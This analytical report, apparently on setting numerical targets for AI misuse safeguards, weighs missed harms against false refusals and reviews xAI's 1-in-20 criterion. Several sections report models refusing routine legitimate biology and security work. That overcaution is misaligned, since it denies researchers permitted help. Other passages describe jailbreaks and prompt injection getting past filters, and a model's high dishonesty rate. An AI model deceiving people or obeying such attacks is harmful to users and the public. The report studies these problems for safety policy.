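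If c is read as a share of time, 1 in 2,000 is 4.4 hours a year. A universal jailbreak that worked for a single day would use up more than five years of that budget if the attacker could get everything they needed in that day. Slow attacks take longer. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, so an attacker who needs 120 answers but can use only two a day would have to find 60 jailbreaks in succession. Rapid patching therefore protects against slow attacks much better than the 4.4-hour figure suggests, but only if the developer finds out about the jailbreak.

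Developers do not have to assume independence. The chance that a request gets past three layers is always

P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

The three layers in the first section each miss 10 percent of harmful requests when tested alone, and multiplying those rates gave a combined miss rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the second layer misses 40 percent of the requests that get past the first, and the third misses half of those that get past both, the combined rate is 2 percent. The target for each later layer should therefore apply to attacks that have already beaten the earlier ones, and the red team's successful attacks on the first layer are the right ones for testing the second.

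The most valuable extra layer is often one that fails for different reasons than the existing layers. A second classifier trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss the same attacks. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA never sees the attacker's conversation with the model, so wording that gets past the classifiers won't help a suspicious order pass screening.

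## Setting a target for false refusals

A developer could meet any target for missed harms by refusing every request, so it also needs to limit how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. Engineers in several fields set a similar second limit and usually make it much looser than the first.

### Serviceability, spurious trips and lost signals

EN 1990 sets a one-year target β of 2.9 for a lasting loss of usefulness, or 1.9 failures per 1,000 a year. This is far looser than its target for collapse. The JCSS model code recommends an even looser β of 1.7, or about 45 failures per 1,000 a year, when extra stiffness has a normal cost.

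EN 1990 lists no target β for effects that disappear when the load is removed. Engineers instead limit the share of time these effects occur. They check a floor's temporary sag under a "frequent" load, which for buildings is a level the actual load exceeds about 1 percent of the time. Most false refusals are closer to temporary sag than to permanent damage, since the user loses a few minutes rewording the question or asking another model.

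Chemical plants have safety systems that shut down a process when something goes wrong, such as the pressure getting too high. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, grades them by how often they fail when needed. A system at the second level must have a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The standard also requires the plant's owner to write down the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips, which are shutdowns without a real cause, for each safety function. It sets no universal limit on that rate.

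The number of sensors that must agree before a shutdown affects both errors. Suppose each pressure sensor silently stops working 0.02 times a year, and staff discover this only at a yearly test. Each sensor also gives a false alarm 0.05 times a year, which staff fix within a day. With independent failures, the standard approximations give these results:

| Sensors that must signal danger | Fails when needed | Spurious trips |
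|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 years |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 10 years |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 73,000 years |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 24,000 years |

No real plant would go 24,000 years without a spurious trip, because a power fault can affect all the sensors at once. Still, two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, which moving that sensor's alarm level cannot do. Combining AI classifiers can help for the same reason. Perez and Sharma average the scores of a separate classifier and a probe, which is a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations and takes very little compute. The probe and the separate classifier made less similar errors than a pair of separate classifiers did, and combining them let through fewer attacks at the same refusal rate.

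Satellite navigation for aircraft is the closest precedent, because its standard sets numerical limits on both errors. For a Category I approach, in which the pilot must see the runway by about 60 metres above the ground, Annex 10 of the International Civil Aviation Organization limits the integrity risk to 2 in 10 million per approach. This is the chance that the position is wrong by more than a set alert limit and the pilot isn't warned within six seconds. The continuity risk, the chance that the service drops out unexpectedly, can be up to 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. Over a 150-second approach, that is about 80 in a million, or 400 times the integrity risk.

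The receiver calculates a cautious upper bound on its position error and withdraws the service if the bound exceeds the alert limit. This rule is similar to a classifier's cut-off. A more cautious bound makes undetected errors rarer but interrupts more good approaches.

Annex 10 also sets a third figure, availability, which is the share of time the service is usable. It must be between 99 and 99.999 percent, depending on local needs. Availability is separate from continuity because a pilot who knows before take-off that there is no signal can plan another approach, while one who loses it near the ground has to climb away. The distinction is useful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design project ends the project. If a safeguard refuses 0.05 percent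 of exchanges and a task takes 200 exchanges, the chance of at least one interruption is about 10 percent, assuming refusals are independent of each other. A developer whose customers run agents would need a limit per task as well as one per exchange, and could count topics that it openly blocks under availability.

### Which error to fix first

Perez and Sharma fixed the rate of false refusals first. They adjusted each classifier's cut-off until it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and then measured how many recorded jailbreak attempts got past it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, which holds one error rate at a chosen level and minimises the other. Fixing the false refusal rate makes comparisons fair, since any classifier can look robust if it is allowed to block more.

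The researchers then ran the final system silently on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87 percent drop from the first generation, which had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. That comparison overstates the improvement. The older design refused 0.073 percent of production traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for the new paper, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent, but the final system needed much less computation and did better against the red team.

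The older design and the first intermediate design both used cut-offs that gave a rate of 0.1 percent on WildChat, but their rates on production traffic differed by a factor of two. A target for false refusals therefore has to specify the traffic it applies to.

The reverse order is to set a target rate for missed harms and accept whatever rate of false refusals results. The hypothetical classifier from the first section gives legitimate requests an average score of 30 and harmful ones an average of 70, with a standard deviation of 10 for both.

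| What the developer fixes | Cut-off | False refusals | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals at 0.1% | 60.9 | 0.1% | 18% |
| Missed harms at 0.1% | 39.1 | 18% | 0.1% |

With this classifier, no cut-off brings both error rates down to 0.1 percent. A normal curve has 0.1 percent of its area beyond 3.09 standard deviations, so the two averages would have to be at least 6.2 standard deviations apart, but they are only 4 apart. A developer can do this check before committing to any targets, using measured scores in place of normal curves. If the two targets are incompatible, the developer has to improve the classifier, restrict who can use the model, or relax one of the targets.

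Anthropic used something like the reverse order for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the launch safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. This rate is per session, while the 0.05 percent rate is per exchange. If each exchange had an independent 0.05 percent chance of a flag, 4.9 percent of 100-exchange sessions would be interrupted. Anthropic later explained that it released the model with a crude biology classifier and narrowed it afterwards because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

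Some of the narrowing changed what counts as a false refusal. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool can expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which the old rules had forbidden. The new rule may well be sensible, but because of it, the 60 percent does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling attackers from defenders. The figure is also relative. Without the actual interruption rate, and the rate of missed harms before and after the change, an outsider cannot check that the developer reduced interruptions without missing more harms.

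### Why nearly all flags are false

Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges a day and its safeguards flag 0.05 percent of them, or 5,000. If ten exchanges a day are dangerous and the safeguards catch all ten, the other 4,990 flags, or 99.8 percent of the total, are false. If the safeguards miss some of the ten, the share of false flags is slightly higher.

In general, if a fraction π of exchanges is harmful, the safeguards catch a fraction D of those, and they flag a fraction F of the legitimate ones, the share of flags that are correct is

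π·D / [π·D + (1 − π)·F].

With π at one in a million, F dominates the denominator, so the overall flag rate, which a developer can measure without judging any individual case, almost equals the rate of false refusals. For half the flags to be correct, the safeguards could raise only 20 flags a day, 250 times fewer.

A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is dangerous from one in a million to up to 1 in 500. That is high enough to justify withholding an answer or sending the question to a weaker model, but far too low to justify banning the user. Reviewing every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 52 people working full time. Counting repeated flags on an account would be of limited help, because a virologist who asks about viruses every day would soon have more flags than most malicious users.

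### Pricing the two errors

If both errors have known costs, a developer can calculate the best cut-off. Let C_M be the average cost of a missed harm and C_F the cost of a false refusal. At cut-off t the expected cost per request is

L(t) = π·C_M·[1 − D(t)] + (1 − π)·C_F·F(t).

The detection curve plots D against F as the cut-off moves. It starts steep, because the highest-scoring requests are mostly harmful, and flattens as the classifier begins to block ordinary ones. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives the slope of the curve at the best cut-off:

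dD/dF = (1 − π)·C_F / (π·C_M).

At that point, blocking slightly more would cost as much in extra refusals as it saved in harm. For the invented classifier, the slope at cut-off t is e^(0.4(t − 50)), so the best cut-off is

t* = 50 + 2.5·ln[(1 − π)·C_F / (π·C_M)].

The table applies this with one harmful request in a million and a cost of $1 for each false refusal.

| Average cost of a missed harm | Best cut-off | False refusals | Missed harms |
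|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 61.5 | 0.08% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 55.8 | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| $1 million | 50.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| $10 million | 44.2 | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 38.5 | 20% | 0.08% |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the cost of a missed harm that a chosen false refusal rate implies. A developer who fixes false refusals at 0.05 percent with this classifier is acting as if a missed harm cost about $5,700. That could be about right for fraud or minor hacking, but it would be absurdly low for a biological weapon unless the classifier were much better than this one or other safeguards stopped most of the harm. Anyone who fixes a refusal rate first should do this calculation.

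Sending a blocked request to a weaker model lowers C_F, because most users still get a usable answer. The formula then gives a stricter cut-off. C_F falls less for agents. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened.

The harm from one false refusal is also easy to confuse with the total harm from all of them. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) rates the risk from excessive refusals as "equally serious" as the risk of aiding misuse. This is defensible as a comparison of totals, since blocked research and missed outbreaks also lead to deaths. But if it meant that one false refusal was as bad as one missed harmful request, the best cut-off in the example would be about 85, and the classifier would miss 93 percent of harmful requests.

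The cost rule is unreliable for catastrophic harm. When C_M is uncertain by a factor of 100, say between $100,000 and $10 million, the best rate of false refusals could be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.7 percent. The previous section's estimates for engineered epidemics were even more uncertain. The slope is also hardest to measure at the extreme cut-offs that matter here, because few test requests score near them. Finally, the rule assumes that the detection curve is fixed, but attackers change it by rewriting their requests until the requests score below the cut-off.

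The cost rule seems suitable for frequent, limited harms such as fraud, where losses can be counted and a wrong price can be corrected. For biological weapons, a developer would do better to take the limit on missed harms from a harm budget, then reduce false refusals as far as that limit allows. The structural codes similarly set a minimum level of life safety that overrides the economic optimum.

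### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can be tiny even when one profession can hardly use the model. Suppose professional biology makes up 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges, and the safeguards refuse 40 percent of those biology exchanges, or 4,000. If they refuse another 1,000 exchanges among everyone else, the average refusal rate is still only 0.05 percent, but a biologist's exchange is about 4,000 times as likely to be refused as another user's. Perez and Sharma saw a mild form of this effect. With both cut-offs set to the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

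A false refusal rate of 40% is realistic for some kinds of work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, using tasks written by 14 experts. Sixty-one tasks were routine analyses adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The other 46 looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only its sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

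The systems refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across systems, which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to filters that react to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the biology. OpenAI's filters, for example, blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks before GPT-5.5 could process them, and the model itself refused only another 4 percent.

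A filter that blocks a larger share of legitimate work than of hazardous work is worse than chance, and changing its cut-off cannot fix it. But the test is deliberately hard for such filters, because its authors put alarming words in the routine tasks and hid the hazards where a text filter does not look. The figures therefore do not predict how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic. The authors also say that a perfect agent might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks, so the 74 percent may include some justified refusals.

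Asking the models to judge the tasks instead of performing them helped only a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the hazardous tasks, up from 13 percent. In one configuration, GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks rose from about 4 to 20 percent, so many of the added refusals were of legitimate tasks.

A later model, Grok 4.6, did considerably better. LatchBio, which runs the benchmark, found that it was the only model to score above 50 percent on both measures, and that nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a filter. xAI reports that it refused 59.2 percent of the concealed hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, so it still let through about two in five hazards and failed to complete about a third of the legitimate tasks.

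The original paper reports the two rates separately. The later ranking combines them into one score, which LatchBio describes as a weighted sum and xAI as a harmonic mean. Both methods give Grok 4.6 about 62 percent, but they differ widely for a model that refuses everything. Such a model gets 100 percent on one measure and zero on the other, so an equally weighted sum gives it 50 percent and a harmonic mean gives it zero. Either score includes an unstated choice about how many false refusals to accept for each hazard caught, so a developer with two targets needs the separate rates.

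Weidener and colleagues use a different single score, Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the rate of false refusals. They gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in sets of three that differed only in the target protein, which ranged from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than earlier versions but was no better at detecting the riskiest requests, and its J was 65 percent lower. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed harmful requests and a percentage point of false refusals. If one request in a million is harmful, the cost rule supports that weighting only if a missed harm is a million times as bad as a false refusal.

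The two benchmarks also differ on what counts as a false refusal. BioSecBench-Refusal classes designing a protein that binds to a cobra toxin as routine work, while RefusalBench puts designing one that binds to a bacterial toxin in its riskiest tier, where a refusal improves the score. A target for false refusals therefore needs a written list of which requests count as legitimate, just as a target for missed harms needs a definition of harm.

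Marshall and eight co-authors (2026) drew that boundary in more detail with BioTIER, a set of expert-written prompts in three groups: topics to restrict for nearly everyone, risky topics suitable for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to all. Each model gets one score for refusing the first two groups and another for answering the third. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from repeated runs of the same 542 prompts. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of open biology questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3 to 56.7 percent, while its refusals of hazardous ones stayed near 99 percent. Anthropic had evidently reduced false refusals while barely changing how often the model answered hazardous questions, but it still failed to answer more than four in ten questions that SecureBio thinks anyone should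 be able to ask.

Complaints from working scientists fit these numbers. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested a question about removing human cells from patient samples, which makes it easier to read the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Openly downloadable models answered, and an expert graded the best answers at 85 percent, above the 75 percent for Anthropic's older Opus 5. One question proves little about how often models refuse, but it helps illustrate the effects of a false refusal. If a freely available model gives an equally good answer, refusing prevents no harm and only hinders the scientist, who may move to a model that nobody monitors.

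Less independent data is available on false refusals for security researchers. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model is more capable, and accepts that they will keep blocking some benign work. The classifiers still redirect penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. If a developer set a single target for all users, these cases would hardly affect whether it was met. Just as structural engineers check each floor for sagging rather than the average floor, the developer could set limits for named groups, such as clinicians, molecular biologists and people who defend networks.

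### Verified access

The most direct way to reduce false refusals for these groups is to verify who the users are. A classifier works only from the text of a request, and an attacker and a vaccine researcher can send the same text. Checking identity and employer adds information that helps tell them apart, which improves the tradeoff between false refusals and missed misuse.

Several programmes now give vetted users access that other users don't get. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists with looser biology safeguards and all other safeguards in place, and runs a parallel scheme for network defenders. It also limits the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers and offers selected institutions a less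 restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses.

Verified access loosens one limit without the other only if few attackers pass the check. Suppose the public gets the invented classifier at a cut-off of 39.1, which misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests and refuses 18 percent of legitimate ones. Verified users get a cut-off of 60.9, which swaps the two figures. If a fraction a of harmful requests comes from verified accounts, the overall rate of missed harms is

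(1 − a)·0.1% + a·18%.

If 1 percent of harmful requests come from verified accounts, the overall rate of missed harms nearly triples, to 0.28 percent. To keep it below 0.2 percent, no more than about 1 harmful request in 180 can come from a verified account. If verified users face no safeguards, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The identity check is therefore a safeguard with its own rate of missed harms, and it needs its own target.

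That target may be hard to meet, because credentials are better evidence of competence than of intentions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In these cases, scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A check on qualifications might have admitted some of them, and a trained scientist can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice can. Attackers can also steal or rent a legitimately verified user's account. Verification does give the developer a real name and an employer to contact, which makes monitoring more useful and bans harder to evade. Looser classifiers for verified users therefore make most sense when the developer also monitors those users more closely.

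The check also creates false refusals when it turns away legitimate users or never reaches them. Anthropic has so far offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it plans to expand. OpenAI, by contrast, lets eligible organisations anywhere in the world apply for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology model, according to a September update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). A user of OpenAI's forum complains, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that such schemes favour selected institutions over ordinary academics, particularly in countries such as Brazil. If 30 percent of the legitimate biologists in the example above get verified, the refusal rate for all legitimate biologists falls only from 18 to about 13 percent. A developer that measured false refusals only among verified users would report 0.1 percent.

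## Numerical limits adopted so far

The clearest numerical limit on missed harms that an AI developer has published came from xAI, which makes the Grok models and now trades as SpaceXSI (*Terms of Service*, 2026). From August 2025, xAI accepted a system for release if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In June 2026, the company replaced its framework with one that contains no numerical limit. Other developers and the legislators who regulate them have mostly specified dangerous abilities or severe harms, without giving a probability for either.

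### The 1-in-20 criterion

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) appeared in February 2025, applied only to future models and promised a revision within three months. The revision took six. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, the company listed five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining the materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters would block detailed help with any of them. With the biosecurity group SecureBio, xAI wrote an internal test set of restricted and benign queries, and its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on the restricted ones.

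xAI's 5 percent limit on the answer rate resembles a structural target in that it applies to a named domain and has a decision tied to it, but xAI did not publish how it derived the number. Its framework focused on events that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It contained no estimate of how many attackers there might be or how much an answer would help them, so a reader cannot tell how often such an event would happen at that rate.

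xAI also did not specify whether the queries in its criterion included jailbreaks, or how many times an attacker could try. At 5 percent per query, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The limit was an average over the whole test set. If questions about one of the five steps made up 4 percent of the set, a system could answer every one of them and still pass.

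xAI set no limit on false refusals either, although the test set already contained benign queries. It later rated excessive refusals as a risk equal to aiding misuse, but never gave them a separate limit.

### Results while the limit was in force

xAI publishes a model card, a report on a model's tests, with each major release. The table gives results from three of the cards that it issued while the limit applied. None of the three mentions the limit.

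| Model card | Test | Answered or missed | The same under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | General harmful requests | 0% | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | General harmful requests | 5–7% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Restricted biology, input filter only | 3% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Restricted chemistry, input filter only | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | General harmful requests | 0% | 0–2% |

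Only the two filter rows concern the kind of query that the criterion covered. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the attack on the filter was prompt injection, which adds text meant to override the system's instructions. If attacks did not count towards the limit, the filter met it on its own. If they did count, the filter missed four times as many biology queries as the limit allowed, and the whole system met the limit only if the model refused more than three quarters of them. The model may well have done so, since it rarely answered jailbroken requests in the general test, but xAI gave no combined figure for the filter and model.

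In the general test, Grok 4.1 answered fewer harmful requests with jailbreaks than without, probably because xAI used fixed jailbreak templates, which the model could recognise as a sign of bad intent. Low rates on such a test are weak evidence of how the model would respond to new jailbreaks. xAI also disclosed in the November card that its earlier cards had mistakenly covered only English prompts, so the zero reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) does not apply to the five other languages it thought it had tested.

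That first card described filters for biological and chemical weapons but gave no test result for them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the filter refused "almost all" direct requests about restricted topics but gives no figure. An outsider could therefore compare the company's results with its limit for only one of these three models, and only for part of the system.

Critics objected to both the evidence and the limit. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence of robust safeguards, though not a complete safety case, and calls xAI's claims "dubious". About a week after xAI published its framework, Grok 4 complied with a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused soon afterwards. One such answer does not prove that the system broke the limit, because a limit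 of 1 in 20 permits some of these answers, however dangerous they are.

The more serious criticism is that a rate measured on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence of how well the system resists a universal jailbreak. This applies more to xAI's method of measurement than to the idea of a limit, because a red team free to look for new attacks could also measure a rate.

xAI had a second numerical limit, which a model exceeded almost at once. The company would accept a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Within about a week it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent, which led to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reporting a breach. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That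 may be a reasonable case for releasing it, but the written limit had no exception for coding models. The two versions of Grok 4.1 that followed scored 49 and 46 percent, just inside the limit.

### From a number to a judgement

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the 1-in-20 figure and adopted California's definition of a catastrophe. The human toll that mattered fell from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, yet the permitted answer rate stayed the same. This is a further sign that xAI had not derived the rate from an amount of harm. The December text also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark had identified, so a model that missed a limit could still go ahead.

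xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, contains no numerical limit, and no later version seems to have restored one. xAI now considers the scale and probability of harm, reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, adds safety margins and reaches an overall judgement on the evidence. The framework does not give the tiers' boundaries. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) places the model below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but outsiders cannot check this because the framework does not give the threshold values.

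Poor test results do not seem to be why xAI dropped the figure. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets. It answered 0.04 percent of requests in a set of standard jailbreaks and 3.9 percent in StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test. In a cybersecurity test, xAI reported that the model complied with 6.9 percent of the requests it should have refused and refused none of the benign ones. Since xAI already measures both kinds of error, it could set a limit on each.

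Whether Grok 4.6 met a 1-in-20 limit would still depend on the test. It answered none of the openly dangerous biology questions in one internal set. In another internal set, made up of questions that are not malicious but could help someone build a weapon, it answered 9.3 percent of the most severe group. It also answered about two in five of the requests with concealed hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal. The three tests define a restricted query differently, so a limit means little until the developer publishes its definition.

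### Capability thresholds at other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Most of them are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, set a similar threshold at a model that could give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats.

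These descriptions specify an attacker and a kind of help, but not how often the attacker may succeed once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI did define severe harm, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers still cannot tell whether the company would accept a 1 percent annual chance of such harm or only one in a million.

A policy can also contain a number without limiting risk. The coding company Magic, another of the twelve, chose a score of 50 percent on a public programming test as the point at which it would need fuller evaluations and safeguards. That score determined when the company would look more closely, but not how much danger it would accept.

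Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model's ability before release without knowing how many people will try to misuse it. They also save effort on models that are too weak to matter, which is how Microsoft justifies its approach. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is meant to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, and it leaves other models to the company's ordinary rules. Microsoft expects to revise the framework significantly as methods mature.

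### An assessment of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded the developers' policies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance to AI, following a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published earlier that year. Almost all the developers scored below 10 percent on defining a risk tolerance.

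Campos and colleagues proposed that a developer first state its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity. The developer then turns that tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds: if the model reaches a given level of ability, the safeguards must reach a given level of performance. In these terms, xAI's 1-in-20 figure was a threshold for safeguards, while most other developers published thresholds for ability. Neither xAI nor these developers stated the risk tolerance needed to judge whether their thresholds are strict enough.

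The low scores may not reflect what companies do in practice, because the assessment grades only what they have written down, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The weights are also a matter of judgement. Nuclear and aviation engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long records, but a standard taken from those industries requires AI developers to produce numbers that nobody yet knows how to estimate well. That is a fair defence for lacking precise risk estimates but a poor one for having no risk tolerance at all, since a company can decide how much harm it would accept before it can measure how much it causes.

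### Harm definitions and acceptance criteria in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. xAI's December framework reproduces this definition.

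The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. It prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

| Document | Severity it names | Limit on probability | Limit on answer rate |
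|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | Below 1 in 20 |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | Below 1 in 20 |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | None |
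| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Left to the developer | None |

Words like "material" and "unreasonable" leave a court to decide what probability is acceptable, probably only after something has gone wrong. Structural law once left that judgement unstated too, implicit in its safety factors, but builders could design to those factors.

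SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties for those that do not. A company that includes a numerical limit in its framework is therefore legally bound by it, which gives companies a reason to leave the number out, because a vague promise is harder to break. There is no evidence that xAI removed its limit for this reason. It restated the limit two days before the law took effect and kept it for six months afterwards. Still, a legislator who wants explicit targets would have to require them, since developers that volunteer them are the most exposed to penalties.

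The European Union goes further towards a decision rule. Developers who follow the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also add a safety margin for later improvements in the model, errors in the tests, and safeguards that users get around. METR (2025) offers a template for such a framework with a section on "risk acceptance determination", and xAI's 2026 framework follows the same sequence.

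The margin has the same purpose as a partial safety factor, but the Code does not specify its size or the target from which a developer could calculate it. Developers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so two of them could comply while accepting risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. However, the Code requires developers to justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office, which can see more than the public does, so xAI's missing tier boundaries may exist in a fuller version.

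### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people actually care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

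Suppose a company accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack each year and expects 20 attempts. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 5 in a million, which is too small to detect in a trial with human participants. If the safeguards let through only 1/2,000 of the increase the model would otherwise provide, the model without safeguards may raise the chance of success by up to one percentage point. The risk threshold therefore limits the model's ability and sets a minimum strength for its safeguards, while a capability threshold alone doesn't specify how strong the safeguards must be.

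A risk estimate too unreliable to decide a release is arguably also too unreliable to set a capability threshold, which hides the same error behind a test that looks objective. The best reply is that a company estimating risk a week before launch has a strong motive to find a low number, whereas a threshold set a year earlier can go through outside review and include a generous margin. Building codes also rely on limits set in advance, but the committees that write them have far better data and recalibrate the limits. A capability threshold derived once from a weak estimate needs a revision date.

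Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable. Fraud and common cybercrime seem the natural places to start because their losses are frequent enough to count.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many developers judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. In both of its 2025 frameworks, xAI allowed its models to answer restricted requests if the information was readily available, for instance through an internet search. In April 2026, xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 did "not pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, as long as it announced the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

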